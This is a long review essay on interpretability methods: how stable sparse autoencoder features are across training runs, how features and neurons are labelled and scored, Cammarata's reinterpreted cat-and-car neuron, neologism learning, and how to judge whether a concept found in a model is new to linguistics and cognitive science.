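Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They paired the features one to one and measured each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) both for the weights that activate the feature and for the direction it adds to the SAE's copy of the layer's activity. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly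 always close to right angles, so they would rarely meet this threshold.

Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other run. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained with different seeds shared just 30%. Some of the unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted quite well which texts would activate it, but the other dictionary had nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

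Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features came back nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. (The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.) The unstable features were mostly about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, against 11.3% for the stable ones. Removing stable features from the copy before feeding it back into GPT-2 made the model's next-word predictions worse, but removing four times as many unstable features did much less harm.

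A feature found with only one seed may still reflect real structure. The unstable features from different runs filled much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. Similarly, a position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west, with no direction in common. Curved concepts would also lead different runs to different features, since there are many equally good ways to cut a loop into pieces. So when a candidate fails to reappear, the next step is to check whether the other dictionaries cover the same region with different features. If they do, the region may be real, and the name for the single direction should be dropped.

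Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic about individual features. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few features, which they call atoms, drawn from a fixed stock. They prove that if this holds exactly and the atoms occur in enough combinations, the stock is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that described every input exactly would need at least twice as many features at once for some inputs.

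Real dictionaries are usually too small for the whole stock, so the more practical result concerns what a small one learns. For a dictionary of size m, the theory guarantees recovery of atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves fewer atoms outside, which makes T(m) smaller and lets rarer atoms in. The guarantee grows slowly. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed only about twice as many atoms, although simulations recovered far more than the minimum.

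The theory makes three testable predictions. First, common features in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one. About 70% of the common features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries appeared in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. Second, dictionaries trained on different collections of text should overlap. They shared 26–59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%. Third, broad features that split up as a dictionary grows should return once it is large enough. The feature for words beginning with "a" got worse and then better as the dictionary grew. However, this dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest ones, so the splitting may have come from a tight limit on active features.

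These results make it harder to dismiss SAE features as arbitrary, but they are inconclusive for language models, because the tests used embeddings of whole texts and the theory assumes straight directions where Bhalla and colleagues found curves. Some concepts could be stored as atoms and others as curves. Even if the atomic theory is entirely correct, its guarantee is weakest for the rarest atoms, so if an unusual concept fails to reappear, that is fairly weak evidence against it.

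### Untrained networks and random directions

A feature can be stable without being evidence of what the model learned. Language is structured before a network processes it, and an SAE may just be recovering that structure from the network's activations.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. A language model then labelled the features, and the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each word in the trained model's input a new random code every time it occurred. The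 scores then fell to about chance, so the regularities had apparently come from the input words.

In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at any depth. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that each feature in a trained network depended on far fewer features in the preceding part of the network than in a random one. Anyone who finds a surprising feature can therefore run the same search on a randomised copy of the model. If the feature turns up there too, it comes from the text or the method.

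Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead. In one version they fixed its directions at random values, and in another they did so with the weights that decide when a feature is active. A third version let the directions move, but never more than about 37 degrees from a random start. They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
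|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because causal interventions are supposed to be the strongest evidence, yet the partly random SAE did as well there as the ordinary one. An edit can succeed because the chosen features happen to carry enough information about a concept, even if they aren't units the model uses in its computation. Interventions still have some value, but an edit through a proposed new feature should at least do better than the same edit through the best of many random ones.

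### New data and interventions

A description should also hold for inputs that weren't used to produce it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that seemed to represent living rooms. It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 languages other than English. The feature was weaker in all of them and completely inactive in French, which suggests it was closer to a feature for the English words than for the room.

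This test matters even more for a supposedly new concept. We already know what should count as another example of a living room, but for an unfamiliar pattern we have only the description. We therefore have to use the description to predict which new cases will activate the feature, and those cases should differ on the surface from the ones that suggested it.

Interventions also need to test specific predictions. "Negation Meets Commerce", the odd blend from Steerling-8B, could be one category or two. If it is one, strengthening it should make phrases like "isn't it affordable?" more likely in a sales pitch without affecting ordinary negation in a legal contract. If strengthening it adds negations in one place and mentions of supermarkets in another, it is probably two patterns that share a vector. The output could change in either case, so a change alone doesn't show which is right. A failed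 intervention is also ambiguous. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if a feature covers only a patch of a curve, strengthening it pushes the activation off the curve, to values that may never normally occur in the model.

### Whether the pattern is useful

Even if a pattern passes all these checks, finding it may not let anyone do something they couldn't do before. The largest test of this so far had discouraging results for SAEs.

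Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations and other probes on a small selection of SAE features. They expected the features to help most when data were poor, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on altered data such as translations.

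In most of these comparisons, they imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, and they tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. Adding them brought no meaningful gain in the harder conditions either. With flipped labels or altered data, they compared the probes directly and found no general advantage for SAEs.

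Much of an apparent gain for SAE probes disappeared when the researchers improved the ordinary probes. When both kinds read only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the SAE probes use the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, reports that early gains disappeared each time the researchers looked for a stronger baseline.

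Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 when they tried to detect users with harmful intent, including those who use a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the test set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool.

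How much these results count against SAEs depends on what one expected of them. In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, so the test is weak evidence about whether the dictionary is right. That seems correct as far as novelty is concerned. Another commenter imagined that the model's own concept might be "schmarmful intent", which mostly agrees with harmful intent but not always. A probe trained on human labels will do well by finding the human concept, while an SAE that correctly found the model's concept would score lower. This is a serious problem if the aim is to find concepts that people don't have. But the same argument could be used to excuse a bad dictionary, which would also score lower, so one would have to show independently that the model uses "schmarmful intent".

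Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply more broadly in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that in the failed tasks, somebody names a concept first and then tries to detect it or steer the model with it. Good methods for that already exist. SAEs have the advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because they produce a long list of candidates to search. One of their main examples is hypothesis generation, in which researchers ask which concepts in a headline predict whether people will click on it, or which concepts in a speech to Congress predict the speaker's party. A dictionary from news headlines included features for protest, economic inequality and cats, and one from Congress included a feature for complaints about inaction.

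The DeepMind team's experience partly supports them. While preparing its data, the team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts suspiciously well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers doubted that they would have caught this with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own data by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

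Peng, Movva and colleagues explain that an "unknown" concept may be perfectly familiar once somebody sees it. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. Hypothesis generation also tests whether a feature picks out a useful category of text, and a feature can do that even if the language model never uses the category. This work supports using SAEs to look for new concepts, but doesn't establish whether they have found any.

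Economists have begun to use the approach with stricter statistics. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, records which of roughly 10,000 SAE features are present in each written answer from a survey or experiment, then tests every feature for differences between groups. If none of the features really differed, testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would still produce about 500 false discoveries. Carlson's method limits the chance of exceeding a chosen number of such errors, then checks the automatic labels on texts that weren't used to write them. The method reproduced some of the findings of three earlier economics papers and added new ones.

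The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale to a search for ideas unknown to cognitive science. Of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 12 million became active in their sample. If one in 10,000 of those looked coherent and unfamiliar by accident, a full search would turn up 1,200 spurious concepts. Looking at the strangest features first would make this worse, so a candidate chosen for its strangeness needs to be tested on new texts, and preferably with a new dictionary, before it counts as a finding.

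## Describing a pattern in old words or new ones

Once a pattern has passed these tests, someone has to describe it before anyone can look it up in the literature. Another language model usually writes the description, because there are millions of features. The wording matters a great deal, since whoever judges the pattern's novelty will mostly read the description rather than the numbers behind it.

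### How a label is made and scored

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later work adapts. They labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's own MLP modules, so researchers don't have to train an SAE to find it. The procedure has three steps.

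1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the label and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on "colour" and "whilst", and 0 on "autumn" and "the". GPT-4, given the label "British English", might predict 5 for "colour" and "whilst", 5 for "autumn" because Americans usually say "fall", and 0 for "the". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.58. A label that ruled out "autumn" would score 1.

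Other researchers use simpler tests, such as detection, in which a model reads the label and a passage and only has to decide whether the passage activates the neuron. All these tests score a label by how well it predicts activations, which it can do without explaining them. In OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work, published under the same title, Leike, Wu and colleagues warn that a high-scoring label may fail badly on unusual text because it only describes a correlation.

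### Two ways a label can mislead

A label can make a new pattern look familiar. The labelling model learned its vocabulary from people, so when it has to produce a short phrase, it will tend to pick the closest existing one. For example, it would probably label "schmarmful intent", the imaginary concept that mostly agrees with harmful intent, as "harmful intent". If the two concepts agree in 95% of cases, that label would score very well, and the other 5%, the only part that could be new, would look like noise.

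People make the same mistake, which Hewitt and colleagues call confirmation bias. Researchers would like to find recognisable human concepts in a network, so they may stop looking once they have a name that roughly fits. Hewitt and colleagues ask why, if anyone had really located a model's concept of safety, the safety teams at the leading labs weren't already using it.

A poor label can also make a familiar pattern look alien. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that contributes to the answer on two different prompts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Its automatic label covers only when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John, so the neuron can look like an inexplicable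 blend of the two topics.

People looking for new concepts will constantly encounter the second error, because it produces the strange-looking candidates that attract attention. The first error is harder to notice, because a new pattern with a dull label never gets onto the list of candidates.

### Several labels for one neuron

A single short label also can't fully describe a neuron that does several things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) therefore give each neuron five labels in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Their method, PRISM, takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, which cover a wider range than the few strongest examples. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm sort the excerpts into five groups by similarity, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. The method also works for SAE features.

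To score a label, a language model writes ten new texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. One measure is the AUC, where 0.5 again means guessing. The other is

MAD = (mean on fitting texts − mean on random texts) / standard deviation on random texts

If the means are 1.4 and 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, for example, the MAD is 3. The AUC results were:

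| Model and unit | Earlier method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues write that the best-of-five version scored highest everywhere, but on these figures it only tied on GPT-2 Small and lost on Gemma Scope. Picking the best of five labels also raises the score by chance. With ten texts against 1,000, the AUC of an irrelevant label would vary by about 0.09 around 0.5, and the best of five would average about 0.61. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is far above that, so at least one of the five labels usually captured something real. The gain on Llama is smaller. SAE features show no clear gain, though the formula counts ties as failures, and features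 that are inactive on most texts may produce many ties.

PRISM also measures how mixed a neuron is by averaging the similarity between its five labels. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, previously marked as possibly having a single meaning, received one label about numbers and time periods and another about indefinite articles. Kopf and colleagues count this as evidence of several concepts. But "a" descends from the Old English word for "one", and "a week" is a quantity of time, so perhaps the two labels belong together. The measure can't settle this because it compares the labels' wording. It would also rate "cat faces" and "car fronts" as quite different.

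### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Those two labels come from a real case, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others presented it as a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things. Examples like this helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that separating them required tools such as SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to do this on a small language model.

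On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he recalls opening the familiar grid of images and, for the first time, spending a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common. His answer was a V shape. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress it. The Hindustan Times adds that it is active for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

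In similar cases, he advises trying to describe the neuron without groups of nouns, which is a good habit for anyone judging novelty. Nouns mostly name kinds of object, so a pattern that cuts across those kinds will look like a random mixture when we describe it with nouns. In this case the better description made the neuron seem less exotic, since people who study vision are already familiar with pointed shapes.

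Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that both share the V shape. "Pointed things" may therefore be too broad a description, though "cats and cars" was too narrow.

In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons by their most generous measure. The Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can do different things.) He doesn't yet understand 2–4% of the poles.

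With a sample of 500, chance could move the 70% by only about four percentage points. The comparison with 1.7% is weaker because the standard was having an interpretable label in 2023 and having one main meaning in 2026. Newer models can't explain the difference, since both figures concern the same model. Cammarata says that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as "one thing", and that people shouldn't rely heavily on a single score.

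Tests on new text are a better way to judge whether the descriptions are good. DeepTech describes one test in which AI agents used the descriptions of 200 random neurons to write texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. For the descriptions that the researchers could properly assess, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts.

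*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports further tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model could tell from a description alone, with 95% accuracy, whether a passage would activate a neuron. But the alternatives were random texts, which makes the task easier than telling "harmful" from "schmarmful". Agents also used descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is stronger evidence, because the agents had to get the description right and then go beyond the data.

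Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

He seems right about the looseness, at least if the aim is to identify concepts. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch sprouting smaller branches. This process explains very well how the three ended up in one neuron. But no description covers all three without an "or", so anyone checking for novelty would have to look up each one separately. Tigges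 and colleagues are more cautious than the essay on this point. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but that most have either one role or one that clearly dominates.

Nanda's other objection, reported by the Hindustan Times, is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In Nanda's joking example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world. Similarly, if a new idea lies in how familiar neurons combine, labelling them one by one won't reveal it. Many combinations are possible. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. The same post announced a labelling study to test the 90%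 figure.

### Training a new word

Some of Cammarata's neurons have a clear description but no name. One tracks the righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase turns out better than the expensive one. Most people will recognise the feeling, but English has no word for it, and repeating the description each time would be tedious.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that interpretability needs neologisms, meaning new words for the concepts that models learn. They grant that existing words may be able to describe any such concept, but the description could be too long to be useful in practice. Without the word "house", we would have to define a house every time we mentioned one. With it, we can also form "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also doesn't suggest that we already know what the thing is, which should reduce confirmation bias. To stay in use, the word has to be specific enough to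 be informative and general enough to use again.

They also propose a way to put new words into a language model. For every token in its vocabulary, a model stores an embedding, which is the list of numbers it looks up when the token appears in a prompt. Neologism learning adds one token, w, with its own embedding E_w, and trains only those numbers. Each training example consists of a prompt x that contains the new word, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training looks for

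min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L gets smaller as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The rest of the model stays frozen. Without the new word in the prompt, it therefore behaves exactly as before, whereas ordinary retraining could change its behaviour everywhere.

The first experiments taught Gemma human concepts. In one, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Plain Gemma never met the length limits in the test, but many of its responses did when the request used the new word.

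Another new word stood for variety. The researchers tested it by having Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the word, its chance was considerably higher.

The third experiment went in the other direction and is more relevant to machine concepts. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the researchers trained a new word, good-M, on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for an "extremely good-M" tiramisu recipe produced effusive prose. Asking for an "extremely not good-M" answer produced a refusal on safety grounds, although "not" had never appeared with the word in training. On average, Gemma scored the good-M responses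 3.8 out of 5 and the not good-M responses 3.2.

This neatly demonstrates that a trained word can combine with ordinary ones, but we learn less from it about alien concepts. Gemma gives most responses a 4, so it isn't clear that the word made responses any better by Gemma's own scoring. People did learn from it that Gemma gives higher scores to rich language and lower scores to refusals, but that is easy to say in plain English.

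### Asking the model to define the word

A trained embedding is a list of numbers, so the researchers need a way to find out what it means. The post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes their two steps. In self-verbalization, they ask the model for synonyms of the new word or a full description of it. In plug-in evaluation, they replace the new word with that answer in an ordinary prompt and check whether the model behaves the same way.

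Gemma defined a word trained on incorrect answers by writing that such answers show no understanding of the prompt and are "like a digital shrug". The training examples contained no such description, so the model had turned a pattern in the data into a readable definition.

The plug-in step also kept the researchers from dismissing "lack", the strange synonym that Gemma gave for a word trained on one-sentence answers. They first took it for a failure, but when they asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, they got "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." A direct request for a single sentence didn't produce this clipped tone, so "lack" matched the training data better than the researchers' own description did. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model.

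"Lack" worked in plug-in evaluation, but a person who read only that word would never guess that it meant a curt answer. "Telegraphic" would have conveyed the meaning quite well. A definition that works for the model may therefore be useless to people, and a confusing definition is not evidence that the concept itself is hard to understand.

In these experiments the researchers chose the training data themselves, so they already had a good idea of what the words should mean. A search for new concepts would have to start from a pattern that nobody understands. One could train a word on pairs of texts, one in which "Negation Meets Commerce" is strong and one in which it is weak, and ask the model to define the word. It is uncertain whether the definition would be reliable. The post says that nobody has yet worked out when self-verbalization succeeds, and it may do worse when a concept isn't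 closely tied to particular words.

### Can a pattern be both new and understood?

Yudkowsky's question is difficult because a pattern that people can explain in existing words may not be new, but if they can't explain it that way, they haven't understood it. If both claims were strictly true, no pattern could be both new and understood.

A pattern can be new even if it can be described entirely in old words. People can build a new idea from old parts, as Hoare did with quicksort. A pattern counts as old only if its description as a whole, not just each word in it, appears in earlier knowledge.

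That standard can be too easy to meet. Almost any fifteen-word phrase will be missing from the literature, including a good description of the bargain neuron, so it helps to check whether two familiar concepts describe the pattern just as well. If the neuron responds to smugness in texts about shopping, then "smugness" and "shopping" account for it, and only the combination is unrecorded. If it responds to cases that those two concepts can't predict, even together, there is a better argument that it represents something distinct.

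The second half also has exceptions. People can use a pattern correctly without being able to state it, as English speakers do with the order of adjectives in "a big red ball". Researchers could therefore teach a pattern by example, having people study cases of it and then try to recognise or apply it in new ones. Schut and colleagues taught chess grandmasters this way. Success would show that people can learn a concept before anyone has found words for it.

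But people can easily learn the wrong thing from examples. Someone who studied only the cat and car images for neuron 4e:55 could do well on similar images by learning "cats and cars". The test would need V-shaped flames and rounded cars, where the two descriptions give different answers. It would also need questions before the teaching, to check that people didn't already know the pattern.

Even a learner who passed might be unable to say what they had learned. They would have understood the pattern in one sense, but it would be odd to call this transparency, the word in Yudkowsky's title, when the explanation had only moved from a network nobody can read to a person who can't put it into words. Teaching by example can therefore pass on a concept without words, but it doesn't tell us whether the concept is new, because a literature search needs a description of the pattern, or at least a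 set of cases to compare with older ideas.

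## Comparing a pattern with what linguistics and cognitive science already knew

Once we have a description of a pattern, or at least a set of cases, we can look for an earlier account of it. The comparison takes four steps.

1. Choose the reference inventory and the cutoff date before looking at any candidates. Anyone who chooses them afterwards can leave out the one textbook that would spoil the discovery.
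2. State the pattern precisely enough to predict which new cases belong to it.
3. Search for the nearest earlier description, and keep going after finding a book on the same general topic.
4. Decide whether the remaining difference matters.

Suppose that a feature is active on "some" in "Some of the students passed" and on "warm" in "The soup is warm", and that its automatic label, "moderate words that hold something back", makes the pattern sound fairly new. Tests on new sentences then show that the feature is active when a weaker word suggests that a stronger one would be false, as "some" suggests "not all" and "warm" suggests "not hot". Linguists call this scalar implicature, and Laurence Horn analysed it in 1972. The feature is inactive in "If some of the students passed, the teacher will be pleased", where people usually don't infer "not all" either, as Gennaro Chierchia discussed in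 2004. With a cutoff of 2006, this hypothetical feature would be a rediscovery, because both the pattern and its exceptions were already known.

The fourth step needs a rule for which differences make a pattern new. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), experts treated a research idea as novel if it differed from every retrieved paper in at least one core facet, such as its purpose or mechanism. For a pattern in a language model, the facets could be which inputs activate it, how it affects the output and how the model computes it. Being inside a language model can't count as a facet, because every pattern would then qualify as new.

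### What the inventories cover

Several fields have catalogues that can serve as part of a reference inventory:

| Kind of inventory | Example | What it covers | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical annotation scheme | Universal Dependencies (2014) | Word classes and grammatical relations across many languages | Meaning and what speakers imply |
| Lexical database | WordNet (begun in 1985) | Groups of synonyms, linked by relations such as "is a kind of" | Prepositions, pronouns and sentence patterns |
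| Lexical database | FrameNet (begun in 1997) | Typical situations, such as buying, and the roles in them | Situations that its editors haven't reached |
| Psychological feature norms | McRae and colleagues' norms (2005) | Properties that people list for 541 living and non-living things | Abstract ideas, and properties too obvious to mention |
| Catalogue of algorithms | Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* (from 1968) | Methods for sorting, searching, arithmetic and so on | Theories of how people think |

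None of these would have caught scalar implicature, so the inventory also has to include textbooks, handbooks and the research literature.

Universal Dependencies appeared in 2014, but the idea of a grammatical subject is many centuries older, so a match there can still show that a pattern was known by 2006. A catalogue first published before 2006 may include entries that its editors added later, so a match there doesn't prove that the pattern was known by then. It is safest to trace each match to a publication from before the cutoff.

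Inventories can also help compare how whole sets of concepts are organised. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions from THINGS, a database of everyday objects, and asked for the matching word. After 24 examples it got 89% right. They also used its activations to predict people's ratings of how similar two words are. The predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method of representing words. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the activations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

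The overlap between the two sets of concepts is large but far from complete. The part of the ratings that the model fails to predict could reflect concepts that people organise differently from the model, or just noise in the ratings. An overall correlation also doesn't identify which concept to look at.

### Finding what we already know is there

If a method misses concepts that we know a model uses, we shouldn't trust it to find concepts nobody has thought of. Several groups have therefore tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known structure.

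*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a task that researchers already understood well, in which GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that three attributes matter inside the model: the recipient's name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first.

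From these attributes they built a supervised dictionary, meaning one made with knowledge of the right concepts, to serve as a yardstick. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is

u = average activation when Mary is the recipient − average activation over all prompts

If those averages were (5, 1) and (2, 2), for example, the vector would be (3, −1). Adding the vectors for a prompt's three attributes to the overall average should give roughly that prompt's activation.

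They compared SAEs with the yardstick in three ways. The first was whether the model could still do the task with the rebuilt activations, and whether it failed without them. SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on this test, but those trained on general web text did not. The second was whether one could change the recipient from John to Mary by removing one feature and adding another, without changing the other attributes. Ordinary SAEs were markedly worse at this than the yardstick, but TopK SAEs came close to it. An SAE whose directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse. This result is more encouraging than that of Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs edited outputs as well as ordinary SAEs did, though the two tests are quite different.

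The third test, which checked whether the features had a clear meaning, shows why recovery is hard to extend to new concepts. Makelov and colleagues scored each feature against meanings such as "the recipient is Mary". They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the feature's active prompts that fit the meaning with the share of all fitting prompts on which the feature is active. Many features scored above 0.8. A feature would score 0.8 if, for example, it was active on 100 prompts, Mary was the recipient in 80 of them, and there were 100 prompts in all with Mary as the recipient.

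Any feature would score a perfect 1 if "the prompts on which this feature is active" counted as a meaning. To prevent this, Makelov and colleagues allowed only meanings that people had defined, along with some combinations of them. The restriction is sensible, but under it a feature with a previously unknown meaning scores as low as a meaningless one. They acknowledge that imposing the meanings in advance is a central limitation.

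Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, covered much more of language. They took 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from past tense to politeness. For each one they wrote 50 sentences that contained it and 50 minimally edited versions that didn't, such as "Would you please sit down" and "Please sit down". They then searched the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B for any that switched on when the phenomenon was added and off when it was removed. They combined how often a feature did each into one score, so rates of 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.85. The average score of the selected features ranged from 0.64 for Chinese word forms to 0.86 for Chinese syntax.

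Those averages are probably too high, because the researchers used the same scores to choose the features. The features in a single layer are numbered past 75,000. If 75,000 irrelevant features each had a 50% chance of being on for any sentence, they would typically score 0.5, but the best would score about 0.8 on 50 pairs by luck. Real SAE features are off most of the time, which makes high scores by luck less likely, and the researchers also used GPT-4o to check what the selected features responded to. Scores on sentences that weren't used to choose the features would still have been more convincing.

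Jing and colleagues' interventions had mixed results. Strengthening the features for politeness made the output more polite in 60% of cases, compared with 32% for random features. For past tense, the figures were only 12% and 4%. Switching off the features for similes worked slightly less often than switching off random ones. The team concludes that all the phenomena it tested this way showed clear causal effects, which seems too generous.

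In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on activations from DINOv3, an image model. They then checked how many of the labelled object classes in a separate photo collection had a matching feature. A feature matched a class if its average precision for that class was at least 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

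| Method | Classes recovered |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 7.9% |
| Ordinary SAE | 26.4% |
| TopK SAE with nested dictionaries | 57.6% |

On pictures of fish, the best type of SAE recovered seven of ten labelled body parts, and did better on parts that took up more of the picture. The last test, which came closest to real scientific work, used two species of *Heliconius* butterfly that have evolved to look almost identical. Biologists know a few subtle marks that tell them apart. For three pairs of subspecies, Beattie and colleagues ranked the features by how well they separated one subspecies from the other, and an expert examined the top five. The top feature matched a known mark for all three pairs, as did 60–100% of the top five.

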